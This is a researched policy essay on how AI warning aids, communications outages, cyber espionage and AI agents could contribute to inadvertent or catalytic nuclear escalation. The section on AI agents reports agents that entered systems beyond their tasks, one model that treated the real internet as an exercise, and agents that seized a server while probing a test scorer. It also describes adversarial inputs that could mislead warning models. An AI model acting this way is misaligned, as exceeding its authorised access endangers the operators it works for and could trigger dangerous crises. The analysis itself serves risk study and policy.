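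Part of their case rests on "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. In an experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did.

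When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But 40% now chose one of the two, mostly the smaller, which looked more acceptable beside a worse alternative. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate casualty figures are not enough to make people give those casualties proper weight, and that the options offered can change what people choose.

The step from this experiment to AI is more speculative. The participants were ordinary citizens with time to think, they were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, and no AI was feeding them information. A president who believed that missiles were coming would face a different choice under far more pressure. The experiment supports the claim that people judge nuclear options badly even with correct facts, but it does not measure how much worse they would do if an AI system were also supplying information.

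Slovic and Lin illustrate that step with a hypothetical military exercise. An AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement, perhaps wrongly, as possible preparation for an attack. An intruder could exploit this kind of situation without faking a missile launch. A few misleading additions to a large amount of genuine material would be hard to notice and could push an anxious reader towards the worst explanation.

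More information can also prevent false alarms. In 1995, notice of a research launch would have spared Russian radar crews their alarm. The difficulty is getting the right information to the right person in time, and AI could help or hinder that.

### AI in warning centres

American early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, but people interpret the results. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data more quickly, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and detect unusual sensor behaviour. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. A tool that recognised the faulty component in 1980, or the sunlight on clouds in 1983,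 might have prevented the false alarms they caused.

It is not clear how far this has gone. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* asserts that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying systems that are faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's equipment, and that shorten the time between detection and decision. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe a slower process in the United States, with nuclear uses "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They add that the Pentagon is still making progress on using AI to protect NC3 from hackers. Their account is narrower and fits the public record better, but the Chinese ship error occurred in intelligence analysis, one of the areas where the Pentagon is concentrating.

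An AI warning aid could be wrong even if no one interfered with it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a main obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Developers can simulate crisis data, but the simulations contain their own assumptions about what an attack would look like.

Someone could also mislead such an aid deliberately. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make an AI model misidentify it. A model that performs well on ordinary data may therefore still fail on data that an opponent has chosen. These results come from laboratory images, however, and do not establish that the same method would work on missile-warning data, which an outsider cannot easily see or alter.

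Most alarms from even an excellent aid would be false, because real attacks are so rare. A program might detect 99% of real attacks and mistake only one harmless event in 100,000 for an attack. If one event in 100 million is a real attack, only about one in a thousand of the program's alarms will be genuine. An officer who knew only that the program was "99.999% accurate" might wrongly conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

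People sometimes trust such machines too much. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The conference abstract *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) suggests that AI aids may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. But telling officers to be more sceptical would not solve the problem, because some operators in the Pentagon's weapons tests had learned to ignore a correct alarm.

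Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because an attack with five missiles made no strategic sense. Agahi argues that AI systems may lack this kind of political and military context. A modern language model could probably make Petrov's argument if it had the background. But it would get that background from intelligence reports and news, so anyone who had falsified those could mislead both the model and the officer.

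## Could disrupted communications push a state towards nuclear use?

An intruder who cannot fake an attack may still be able to interrupt the links that carry warnings and orders. A failed link may lead a leader to believe that the means of responding are disappearing and that an order will get through now but not in an hour, even though the failure itself is not evidence of incoming missiles.

### From a broken link to a launch

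Suppose a command centre loses contact with some of its missile bases during a confrontation. Links often fail for ordinary reasons, so the officers on duty look for a fault. But they may not be able to rule out an attack, because a dead link can look much the same whatever caused it.

If officers suspect an attack, their leaders have to consider what might fail next. They may think it safer to order a launch while the remaining links still work, or to let local commanders fire on their own if they are cut off. Specialists call the pressure to fire early "use it or lose it".

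Lindsay includes this pressure in a list of 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, but doubts that it would push a clear-headed leader to launch. A leader who learns that their forces are failing and expects retaliation for any launch has more reason to negotiate. Nuclear use might still tempt a panicking leader, or one who is losing a war and hopes a limited strike will shock the enemy into stopping.

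In a simple calculation, how sure of war a leader must be before striking first depends on how much damage the strike would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will attack anyway, and *r* the fraction of the damage to the leader's own country that striking first would prevent. Striking first brings 1 − *r* of the full damage for certain, while waiting brings all of it with probability *p*, so striking first looks better only if *p* is greater than 1 − *r*. The leader would need to be more than 90% sure of an attack if striking first would prevent a tenth of the damage, and more than 50% sure if it would prevent half.

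A broken link can raise the leader's estimate of *p*, since an enemy planning to attack would have good reason to cut communications first. The size of the increase should depend on the circumstances. If faults silence a particular link once a year and attackers do so once a century in calm times, about 1% of failures in those times are hostile. If a crisis makes attacks a hundred times as frequent, half of the failures are hostile, although each one looks the same as before.

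### Which contact is lost

A state that loses its warning sensors, or its links to them, cannot tell whether it is under attack. On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and with NORAD at the same moment. Officers thought it very unlikely that both links would fail together by accident, so they ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. An American bomber flying near Thule then confirmed that the base was intact. The links were supposed to be independent, but a single fault in the telephone network had cut them both.

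Leaders who cannot see an attack coming are likely to protect their forces and themselves by readying bombers, moving mobile missiles or going to a bunker. These steps stop well short of a launch, but a rival may see them and take its own precautions.

Losing contact with nuclear forces is different because leaders may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to act on it. That risk creates pressure to give orders early or delegate launch authority. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they could not reach the president in time. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Delegation makes cutting communications less useful to an enemy, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and some of them will have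 little information.

Lost communications seem to have increased the danger of nuclear use during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, and its crew did not know that the charges were only signals. Accounts differ, but one officer aboard later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, before others talked him out of it.

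A government that loses contact with its adversary can still see attacks and command its forces, but it cannot easily explain an accident, ask about a suspicious movement or agree to stop. During the Cuban crisis, a message between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive, and the Soviet leadership saved time by announcing over public radio that it would withdraw the missiles. Crisis hotlines exist to shorten such delays. Losing contact with an adversary matters most once something else has already gone wrong. It creates less pressure to fire than a government losing contact with its own forces, and governments can use substitutes for a broken link, including ambassadors and broadcasts.

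### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. The disruption lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to Cronk (2010) in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. Early analysis suggested that one launch control centre had transmitted out of turn, leaving crews with information they could not verify. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) traces the problem to the underground cable system that connects the control centres to the silos.

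The crews isolated the fault and restored normal operation. Meanwhile, security forces with television cameras spent several hours checking all 50 launch sites. Officials said backup systems had worked throughout, and that an airborne control centre could have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. They found no sign of deliberate interference. Air Force specialists thought the fault resembled ones at bases in Montana and North Dakota in the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The White House received a briefing three days after the failure, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site*, so officials evidently did not treat it as an emergency for the president.

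*Loss of Control*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, gives a less reassuring account. It states that the control centre lost command of the missiles and the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. The Air Force said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". The two accounts partly concern different capabilities. An aircraft might have been able to launch the missiles while crews on the ground could not monitor them properly. Under the always/never rule, that would have protected the ability to launch when ordered ("always") better than the safeguards against unauthorised launch ("never").

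Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite this outage as the kind of incident that, in a crisis, could bring leaders close to ordering a nuclear attack based on faulty information. The outage alone does not establish this, because the crews received unverifiable data about their own missiles, not a report of an attack, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that officers considered firing early. But it does show that resolving uncertainty can take a long time, since the camera inspection lasted several times as long as a missile's flight from Russia to the United States.

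### The Viasat attack

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 began with a cyberattack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*, the attack was meant to disrupt the Ukrainian armed forces' communications.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Enercon, a German manufacturer, lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. Power Technology reported that Enercon at first said the exact cause was "not yet known", but noted that the service had failed at almost the same time as the invasion began. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reports that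 Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack.

The United States, the European Union and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until May, according to Nextgov's *US and Allies Attribute Attack on U.S. Satellite Provider in Ukraine* (2022). Their intelligence agencies may well have known sooner, since a public accusation is a political decision. The Record reports that the three did not identify a particular part of the Russian military or intelligence services, although Estonia named military intelligence.

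Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack does not show whether a nuclear-armed government would use its weapons under such pressure. Ukraine's forces went on fighting, and no NATO country responded with force to the disruption on its own territory. This is mildly reassuring, but these countries lost mostly commercial internet service, and Viasat says the incident was confined to one consumer-oriented part of its network. An attack that accidentally spread to a satellite that also carried nuclear orders would be far more alarming.

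### The outages of November 2026

Nobody has found an attacker behind the failures that hit American companies and agencies in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down first, on 11 or 12 November depending on the account. On 13 November, a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, followed by Apple and the hotel company Marriott the next day.

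The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, also reported a problem on 17 November. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) identified the affected system as NSANet, an internal network for classified information. The NSA called the problem a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said its most important capabilities were still working. Three days later, people familiar with the matter said the network appeared to be fixed, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

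Officials gave several reasons for ruling out an attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the FBI's cyber teams had joined the investigations from the first day and found no malicious activity. The failures also had different technical causes, and the affected organisations did not blame hackers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government could be "fairly confident" that no state was responsible. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress he was 98% confident, but he had earlier suggested on television that AI might have caused the FAA failure.

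Some experts wanted more evidence. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was the greatest in world history.

Hawley's suspicion is understandable, but there are so many large organisations that some have computer trouble in any given week. After the first big failures, reporters were also more likely to cover minor ones, such as customers being unable to sign in to a hotel website. Failures can also cluster without an attack if many organisations are changing their systems at once. A nuclear command system has far fewer links, so several simultaneous failures there would be a better reason to suspect an attack, although the officers who reasoned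 this way in 1961 were wrong.

### Hurried repairs

AI's part in the November outages was indirect and is easy to exaggerate. In October, researchers using AI had found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Clayton blamed the NSA's outage on efforts to repair the flaw, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA's statement mentions only maintenance.

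The other outages fit this explanation less well. Officials said the FAA's failure began when workers in Arkansas replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer, and said AI had not caused its outage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* attributes the outages as a group to the repair of flaws found by AI, which goes beyond what most of the organisations have said. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) mentions a press report that Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress much the same, but Reuters could not confirm the report.

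Even so, the NSA case is a warning for nuclear systems. Senator Mark Warner said that organisations often feel they must repair AI-discovered flaws all at once, on systems not built for such rapid change. A government that expected a cyberattack during a crisis would have a strong reason to hurry its repairs. If a repair then disabled a communications network, the outage would come when officials were most ready to blame an enemy. Postponing repairs would avoid that danger but leave the flaws open to attack.

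Better information within the government could help, because an officer who knows that engineers are updating a network has an obvious explanation when it fails. Mullin planned to ask companies to tell customers about major updates in advance, partly to reduce the fear that spread online. In November, though, officials had days to share what they knew and correct their early explanations. Nothing published suggests that the outages affected nuclear warnings or orders.

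### Why an outage would probably not start a war

There is a strong case against this worry, because nuclear orders travel by several routes and an intruder would have to block all of them at about the same time and keep them blocked. If the chance of blocking each of five independent routes were one in ten, the chance of blocking all five would be one in 100,000. Lindsay considers such redundancy a basic defence for every part of a nuclear force, and recommends that the backups differ in design so that the same flaw does not affect them all.

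States with nuclear-armed submarines can tolerate waiting, because the submarines would probably survive a first strike. A submarine crew that loses contact with command does not have to fire before its weapons are destroyed, as a missile silo crew might. This greatly weakens the "use it or lose it" argument for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, all of which have submarines that can stay hidden for weeks.

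History also counts against the worry. No publicly known communications failure has led a state to use nuclear weapons, and no bomber left to attack during the 1961 alert. Lindsay observes that none of the hundreds, perhaps thousands, of false alarms led to a launch, even though some happened during crises, and asks whether this reflects luck or the reliability of the organisations involved. Either way, officers have had a lot of practice at treating failures as malfunctions rather than signs of an attack.

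Leaders may also respond to a failing network by backing down, since they would then know that their position was weaker than they had thought. Lindsay warns that this could make a later crisis more dangerous, because the government will have repaired its networks, will trust its rival less and will be more willing to take risks.

### When these protections are weaker

Most of the recorded failures happened in peacetime, when officers could reasonably assume that nobody was about to attack. They are weaker evidence of how people would act in a crisis, when the same failure is more likely to result from hostile action and leaders have less time to investigate it. There are too few cases from tense periods to show how often people would stay calm.

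Redundancy also works only if the backups are independent. In 1961 they were not, and nobody noticed until the fault occurred. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that nuclear systems rely on outside services, such as the electricity grid, that defence officials do not control. AI agents could make simultaneous failures more common, because one attacker can use them against many organisations at once. Leaders might then lose power, telephones and air traffic control together, and doubt that their nuclear links still worked even if they did.

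The risk also depends on the size of a country's forces. Lindsay judges the most dangerous pairing to be a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a stronger nuclear power that is good at hacking, such as North Korea facing the United States. By this reckoning, the United States, Russia and China are at moderate risk because they have larger forces, better defences or both. Backup systems are expensive and need trained operators, so a small nuclear power may have few. It may also have no submarines that could survive an attack. Its rival has more reason to try to disable its command system, because the attempt might succeed.

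A clear-headed leader of such a state, however, would gain little by striking first, because the state could not destroy enough of a large arsenal to limit the damage to itself. The leader might strike anyway to punish the attacker, or in the hope that one explosion would make the attacker stop. Such a state also has a stronger motive to delegate authority in advance, since a threat to retaliate deters little if an attacker could prevent retaliation by cutting a few links.

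North Korea has made a more explicit public threat than most nuclear-armed states. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers its nuclear command system. Outsiders do not know whether it has the equipment or standing orders to carry this out, and the law may be meant mainly to deter. If North Korea would act on the law, cutting its communications to prevent a launch could trigger one.

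## Why might spying on a network be mistaken for preparation to attack?

A government that found a spy in a nuclear network might be more alarmed than if a link had failed, even though a spy tries to leave everything working. The access an intruder needs to copy a computer's data is often enough to wipe the data or shut the computer down, so an owner who discovers a break-in can't tell what the intruder planned to do next.

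Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, ask how the discovery of an intrusion might affect a crisis between the United States and China. Investigators would have some clues to the intruder's purpose. They might suspect an attack if the intrusion began just before the crisis, if there was a burst of traffic between the intruder and the code planted in the network, or if the intruder was in equipment that holds few secrets, such as the controls of a power station. But ordinary spying can produce the same signs, and an attack can occur without them.

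The intruder can't easily reassure the victim. Admitting to the intrusion would help the victim remove it, and a promise only to spy is hard to believe when the same access could be used for sabotage a week later. Defenders also search harder in a crisis, so they are more likely to find an intruder then, even one who has been there for years. The timing may make long-running spying look like preparation for an attack.

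### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Since the 1950s, international relations scholars have written about the "security dilemma", in which a state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up worse off. Ben Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applied the idea to hacking. The argument is a chain of claims, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

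The argument starts with the claim that a state must enter an enemy's network well in advance to do serious, targeted damage. The public record supports this well. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, followed months or years of espionage, and the hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had studied the networks at length. Flooding a website with traffic doesn't require this preparation, but it does little lasting harm.

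Buchanan then claims that states also break into networks to defend themselves, because the best way to learn about a planned attack may be to read the attacker's files. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, show that the agency got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and found details of their past victims, future targets and tools. This is good evidence for the claim about the United States, but for other countries the claim is mostly a reasonable guess, since fewer of their secrets have leaked.

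On this argument, the victim cannot tell these purposes apart and has reason to fear all of them, since the intruder's purpose can change. Chinese military writers agree about the technology. Buchanan and Cunningham quote a 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science that calls the principles of cyber surveillance and cyberattack "essentially identical" and adds that pressing a key may be enough to turn one into the other.

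The last claim is that a frightened victim might escalate. Two intrusions into American networks did frighten officials. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered intruders in military logistics and communications networks. Some assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, investigators found that hackers in Russia had broken into unclassified American networks. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told members of Congress in a secret briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", and the United States hacked into Russian computers to learn more. Neither case led to a military attack on the suspected culprit over the intrusion.

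Buchanan and Cunningham think a crisis could be different. Leaders might want to use a compromised military system before it fails, or might assume the worst of a country that was already threatening them. Anger could make them more willing to take risks. Senior officials may also know less than their specialists about which intrusions are routine, and the specialists may not be present. But leaders might instead decide that the intruder could do little harm, or that the dispute was not worth a war. The United States and China had not been through a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s, so these possibilities were untested.

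The same Chinese book says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham suspect its writers had not thought the risk through, but accept that the writers may have considered it manageable. If Chinese leaders do see spying as routine, they may react calmly to an American intruder but fail to anticipate how Americans would react to a Chinese one.

### Acton's argument about entanglement

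In a 2018 article, James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers a conventional war in which nuclear and conventional forces share systems, including satellites, radars and communication links. The United States acknowledges having several such systems, and Russia and China probably have some too.

An enemy has ordinary military reasons to attack these shared systems. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might do so to gain an advantage in the fighting. Chinese doctrine gives this some support. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science tells planners to study how an adversary's command, intelligence and warning systems fit together, so that they can choose suitable cyberattacks.

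The victim may then misread the purpose of the attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". For example, American early-warning data also guide missile defences, so Russia might interfere with the warning system to help its conventional missiles get through. The United States might then conclude that Russia was weakening those defences before a nuclear strike. Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state fears that it will soon lose the ability to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons, and therefore feels pressure to strike them while it still can.

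In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear warning and command systems. Acton thinks that less extreme reactions, such as nuclear threats or dispersing mobile missiles, could also make nuclear use more likely later. The sharing of systems is documented and the reasons to attack them are plausible, but nobody has observed the misreading or the response in a major war between nuclear powers.

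Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that hacking can cause the same misreading without an attack. Malicious code might accidentally spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Its makers usually cannot test it on the real target, and they need very good intelligence to know what else that target connects to. A state might also blame its current enemy for a third country's hacking.

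Even a government that was certain an intruder was only spying would have reason to worry, because stolen data could reveal where its mobile missiles are. It does not normally learn whether camouflage has hidden the missiles from satellites, but if it finds a spy in its network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed.

A state that doubts it could detect a sophisticated cyberattack may also suspect one without any sign of it. Acton points out that operators might then blame hackers for a failure caused by a worn-out part, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Russian experts disagree about how much to worry. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated and probably not vulnerable, while Sergey Rogov, another prominent scholar, described cyber weapons as probably the most dangerous of the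 new non-nuclear threats.

### One warning centre or ten?

Both arguments treat a nuclear network as a single thing that an intruder either enters or doesn't. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a state has arranged its network. A network with a few large centres and limited connections is efficient and easy to control, but losing one centre can disable the whole system. An attacker confident of disabling it might deliberately start a nuclear war to exploit the advantage. Shared and complicated networks make the attacker less confident, but they also make it easier to hit a nuclear system by mistake or to confuse the people who rely on it.

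| | A few large centres | Many small, well-connected centres |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear only** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Hardest to disable, but costly and inefficient |

Suppose one country sends all its missile warnings through a single centre that does nothing else. A second country uses ten small centres that also direct its conventional air defences, and any one of them could handle the warnings alone. An enemy has a 20% chance of disabling any given centre at a chosen moment. That chance of blinding the first country might tempt a reckless leader. The enemy would have to disable all ten centres to blind the second country, and the chance of that is about one in ten million if the attempts are independent.

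Now suppose the same enemy is fighting a conventional war and wants only to spy on air defences. It has no reason to enter the first country's warning centre, but in the second country it enters all ten. If the defenders have a 20% chance of finding the intruder in each, they have an 89% chance of finding it in at least one, and will then know that an enemy is inside their nuclear warning network during a war.

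The example also suggests a limit to Schneider's scheme. Schneider considers inadvertent escalation most likely when a few large centres are shared, because those are the most valuable targets in a conventional war. But a small centre may well be worth spying on even if it is not worth attacking, since spying on one more computer takes little effort. Spreading a shared network over many sites could therefore protect it from attack but give its owner more intrusions to misinterpret.

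Real networks mix these layouts. Schneider describes modern warning systems as having many sensors, so losing one matters less than it did when a country relied on a few satellites. But the sensors feed a few processing centres, which often handle conventional intelligence too. Command centres are the hardest to penetrate and the most dangerous to lose. Schneider worries most about intruders who alter data, because operators who find one false report may stop trusting the rest.

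This argument is based on network science rather than evidence about particular countries, whose network layouts are secret. Part of it relies on research into how well networks survive random failures, whereas an intruder would look for the most important part of the network. Schneider's main contribution is to explain that scholars may have reached such different conclusions about cyberattacks because they had different kinds of network in mind.

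### The intruder nobody finds

In Buchanan's dilemma, the danger arises when the victim discovers the spy. Lindsay thinks it may be more dangerous if the victim discovers nothing. Unlike nuclear weapons, which deter only if the other side knows about them, a cyber operation usually works only if it stays secret, so the victim keeps overestimating its own strength.

An example shows how this could prevent a settlement. Two states dispute a territory worth 100 points to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. If both expect an even chance of winning, each will accept a deal that gives it at least 40. One of them then secretly sabotages the other's command system, which raises its chance of winning to 80%. It now insists on at least 70. Its rival doesn't know about the sabotage and still insists on at least 40, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. If the rival had known,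 it would have accepted as little as 10.

Spying can have a similar effect without any sabotage if it reveals the positions of missiles that the victim believes are hidden. Of the 21 routes to escalation that Lindsay lists, this is the only one that requires no assumptions beyond rational calculation. The others generally require leaders to panic or misjudge something, equipment to fail, or some special condition to hold.

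The damage war does to both sides limits the danger, though. If war did 20 points of damage to each side instead of 10, their demands would fall to 60 and 30, and they could reach a deal again. A nuclear war would do far more damage than almost any territory is worth, so secrecy is most dangerous when the intruder believes it has disabled most of the victim's ability to retaliate. Lindsay thinks such an operation would be very difficult and that nuclear war by any of these routes is very unlikely.

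### What AI agents add

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" sensitive parts of an adversary's strategic networks during a crisis and cause escalation. It gives this possibility one sentence and no example. It mainly considers software that follows rules written by people, which tends to fail in situations its designers did not expect. The agents of 2026 adapt to new situations much better, so they get into more systems. In the disclosed incidents, agents entered systems nobody had told them to enter, though none of those systems was nuclear.

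The most obvious way AI agents add to the older problem is by misjudging context. A government that wants to avoid provoking a nuclear rival relies on its hackers to recognise a sensitive network and leave. An agent may not realise that a logistics server also carries warning data, or may treat the evidence as part of an exercise, as Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet. An agreement between governments to put nuclear networks off limits would still depend on their agents recognising those networks. Human hackers can also fail to recognise a sensitive network, especially where networks are shared.

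Agents may also take more access than spying requires. OpenAI's agents took full control of at least one Hugging Face server while trying to learn how a test scorer worked. An investigator who found an agent with that level of control in a military network would have good reason to suspect sabotage, and might not know whether anyone was still directing the agent.

Rare mistakes become more likely as an agency runs more spying operations. Suppose that each operation has a 1% chance of straying into a nuclear-related network where defenders find it. An agency that runs 20 operations has an 18% chance of at least one such discovery. If AI agents let it run 500, the chance is more than 99%. The agents might also make the same mistake in several networks at once, which could look like a coordinated campaign.

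More intrusions could also make each one less alarming. In *Roundtable 10-6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), Nina Kollars suggests that constant intrusions by all sorts of hackers may make states reluctant to respond physically to any of them. That seems plausible for office networks, which hackers attack all the time, but it is less reassuring for a warning centre that has never found an intruder.

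The effect of agents' speed is harder to predict. Buchanan and Cunningham judged that a state that began preparing a complex cyberattack only after a crisis had started would almost certainly be too late. If agents reduce the preparation from months to days, states have less need to break into each other's networks in peacetime, so there might be fewer intruders to find. But a victim that found an intruder during a crisis would have more reason to fear an imminent attack, because spying could turn into sabotage before anyone worked out what the intruder's code did.

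AI could speed up that analysis too. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to reassure leaders that no attack is under way by helping them make sense of large amounts of data. That would help most if defenders could identify an intruder's purpose faster than the intruder could change it. But even a complete analysis of the code would not reveal what a government intended to do with its access.

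### Why spying has not led to war

States have spied on each other's nuclear forces for decades without going to war over it. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay objects that cyber operations have not so far caused inadvertent escalation, though they might. Governments that discovered serious intrusions have done nothing, imposed sanctions or retaliated quietly. War did not start even when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis.

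Lindsay also offers reasons for the restraint. Spying taught each Cold War rival what the other cared about and where it would resist. Access to a rival's network is so useful for collecting intelligence that a state may not want to waste it on sabotage. Hacking may also let states compete without open fighting, although players in Schneider's war games were reluctant to use cyberattacks early in a crisis because the attacks seemed too provocative.

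Nye noted in 2018 that one database listed almost 200 state-sponsored cyber operations by 16 countries. None started a war. If each had carried a 1% chance of doing so, there would have been only about a 13% chance of that outcome, so the average risk was probably very low. But that average includes thefts of company secrets and attacks on websites, so it is weak evidence about the risk from an intruder in a nuclear network during a crisis. The database also cannot include operations that victims never found or chose to keep secret.

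The 2024 strikes on Russian radars are a harder test, because they physically damaged a nuclear warning system during a war. In May, Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar station near Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage. Days later, a drone reportedly attacked another station near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan, with less certain results. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although its published nuclear policy already listed attacks on sites needed for a nuclear response among the conditions for possible nuclear use.

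These strikes fit the early steps of Acton's argument. A Ukrainian official told reporters that Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity, which gave Ukraine a conventional reason to attack them. American officials worried that Russia would see the strikes as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Russia's restraint is good evidence that damage to a warning system does not automatically lead to nuclear use, even when a government has publicly reserved that option. A state that can tolerate a drone strike on a radar can presumably also tolerate some spying.

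But two attacks are a small sample. If each had carried a 10% chance of provoking a nuclear response, there would still have been an 81% chance that neither did. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow the drones. Russia would have had much more to fear if the United States had caused the same damage during a war with Russia.

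Russia could also inspect the damaged buildings, count the radars that still worked and identify the attacker. A government that finds malicious code in one radar may need days to discover whether the others contain it too. That uncertainty could make an intrusion more frightening than a drone strike, even if the code has damaged nothing.

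## What if no government ordered the intrusion?

The intruder might be working for criminals or terrorists, or it might be a company's AI agent that has strayed from its task. In September 2026, the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda suggested another possibility, an agent that belongs to nobody. Arguments about spying usually don't cover such intruders, because they assume that a government sent them. In any of these cases, two nuclear powers could face a crisis over an intrusion that neither ordered. This is a new version of catalytic war, in which a third party draws two states into conflict.

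### From small states to terrorists

The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a small amount of a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. In the 1950s, American strategists feared that a small nuclear power might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge the least damaged of the three. They mostly had China in mind, according to Hayes (2018) in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*.

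In 1962 the American strategist Herman Kahn listed catalytic war as one of four kinds of war, alongside those that start by accident, miscalculation or deliberate decision. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, gives the First World War as the example of a catalytic war and quotes Kahn's warning that the spread of nuclear weapons to small states would increase the danger of "arranged accidents". Kobe (1962), in *A theory of catalytic war*, tried to express the idea mathematically. The theory included tables of suspicion, retaliation and casualties for each country, so the question of whom a victim would blame was already part of early work on catalytic war.

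The worry that a small state might start a catalytic nuclear war faded once both superpowers could devastate any small state that tried. This threat depended on their being able to identify the culprit, but no such war has ever occurred.

The third party may also be an ally. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls a strategy "catalytic" when a small nuclear power uses its arsenal to get a superpower to intervene on its behalf. His examples, according to MIT News, are Israel in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) adds South Africa. The ally wants protection, not a war between great powers, but it may still draw its protector into a confrontation.

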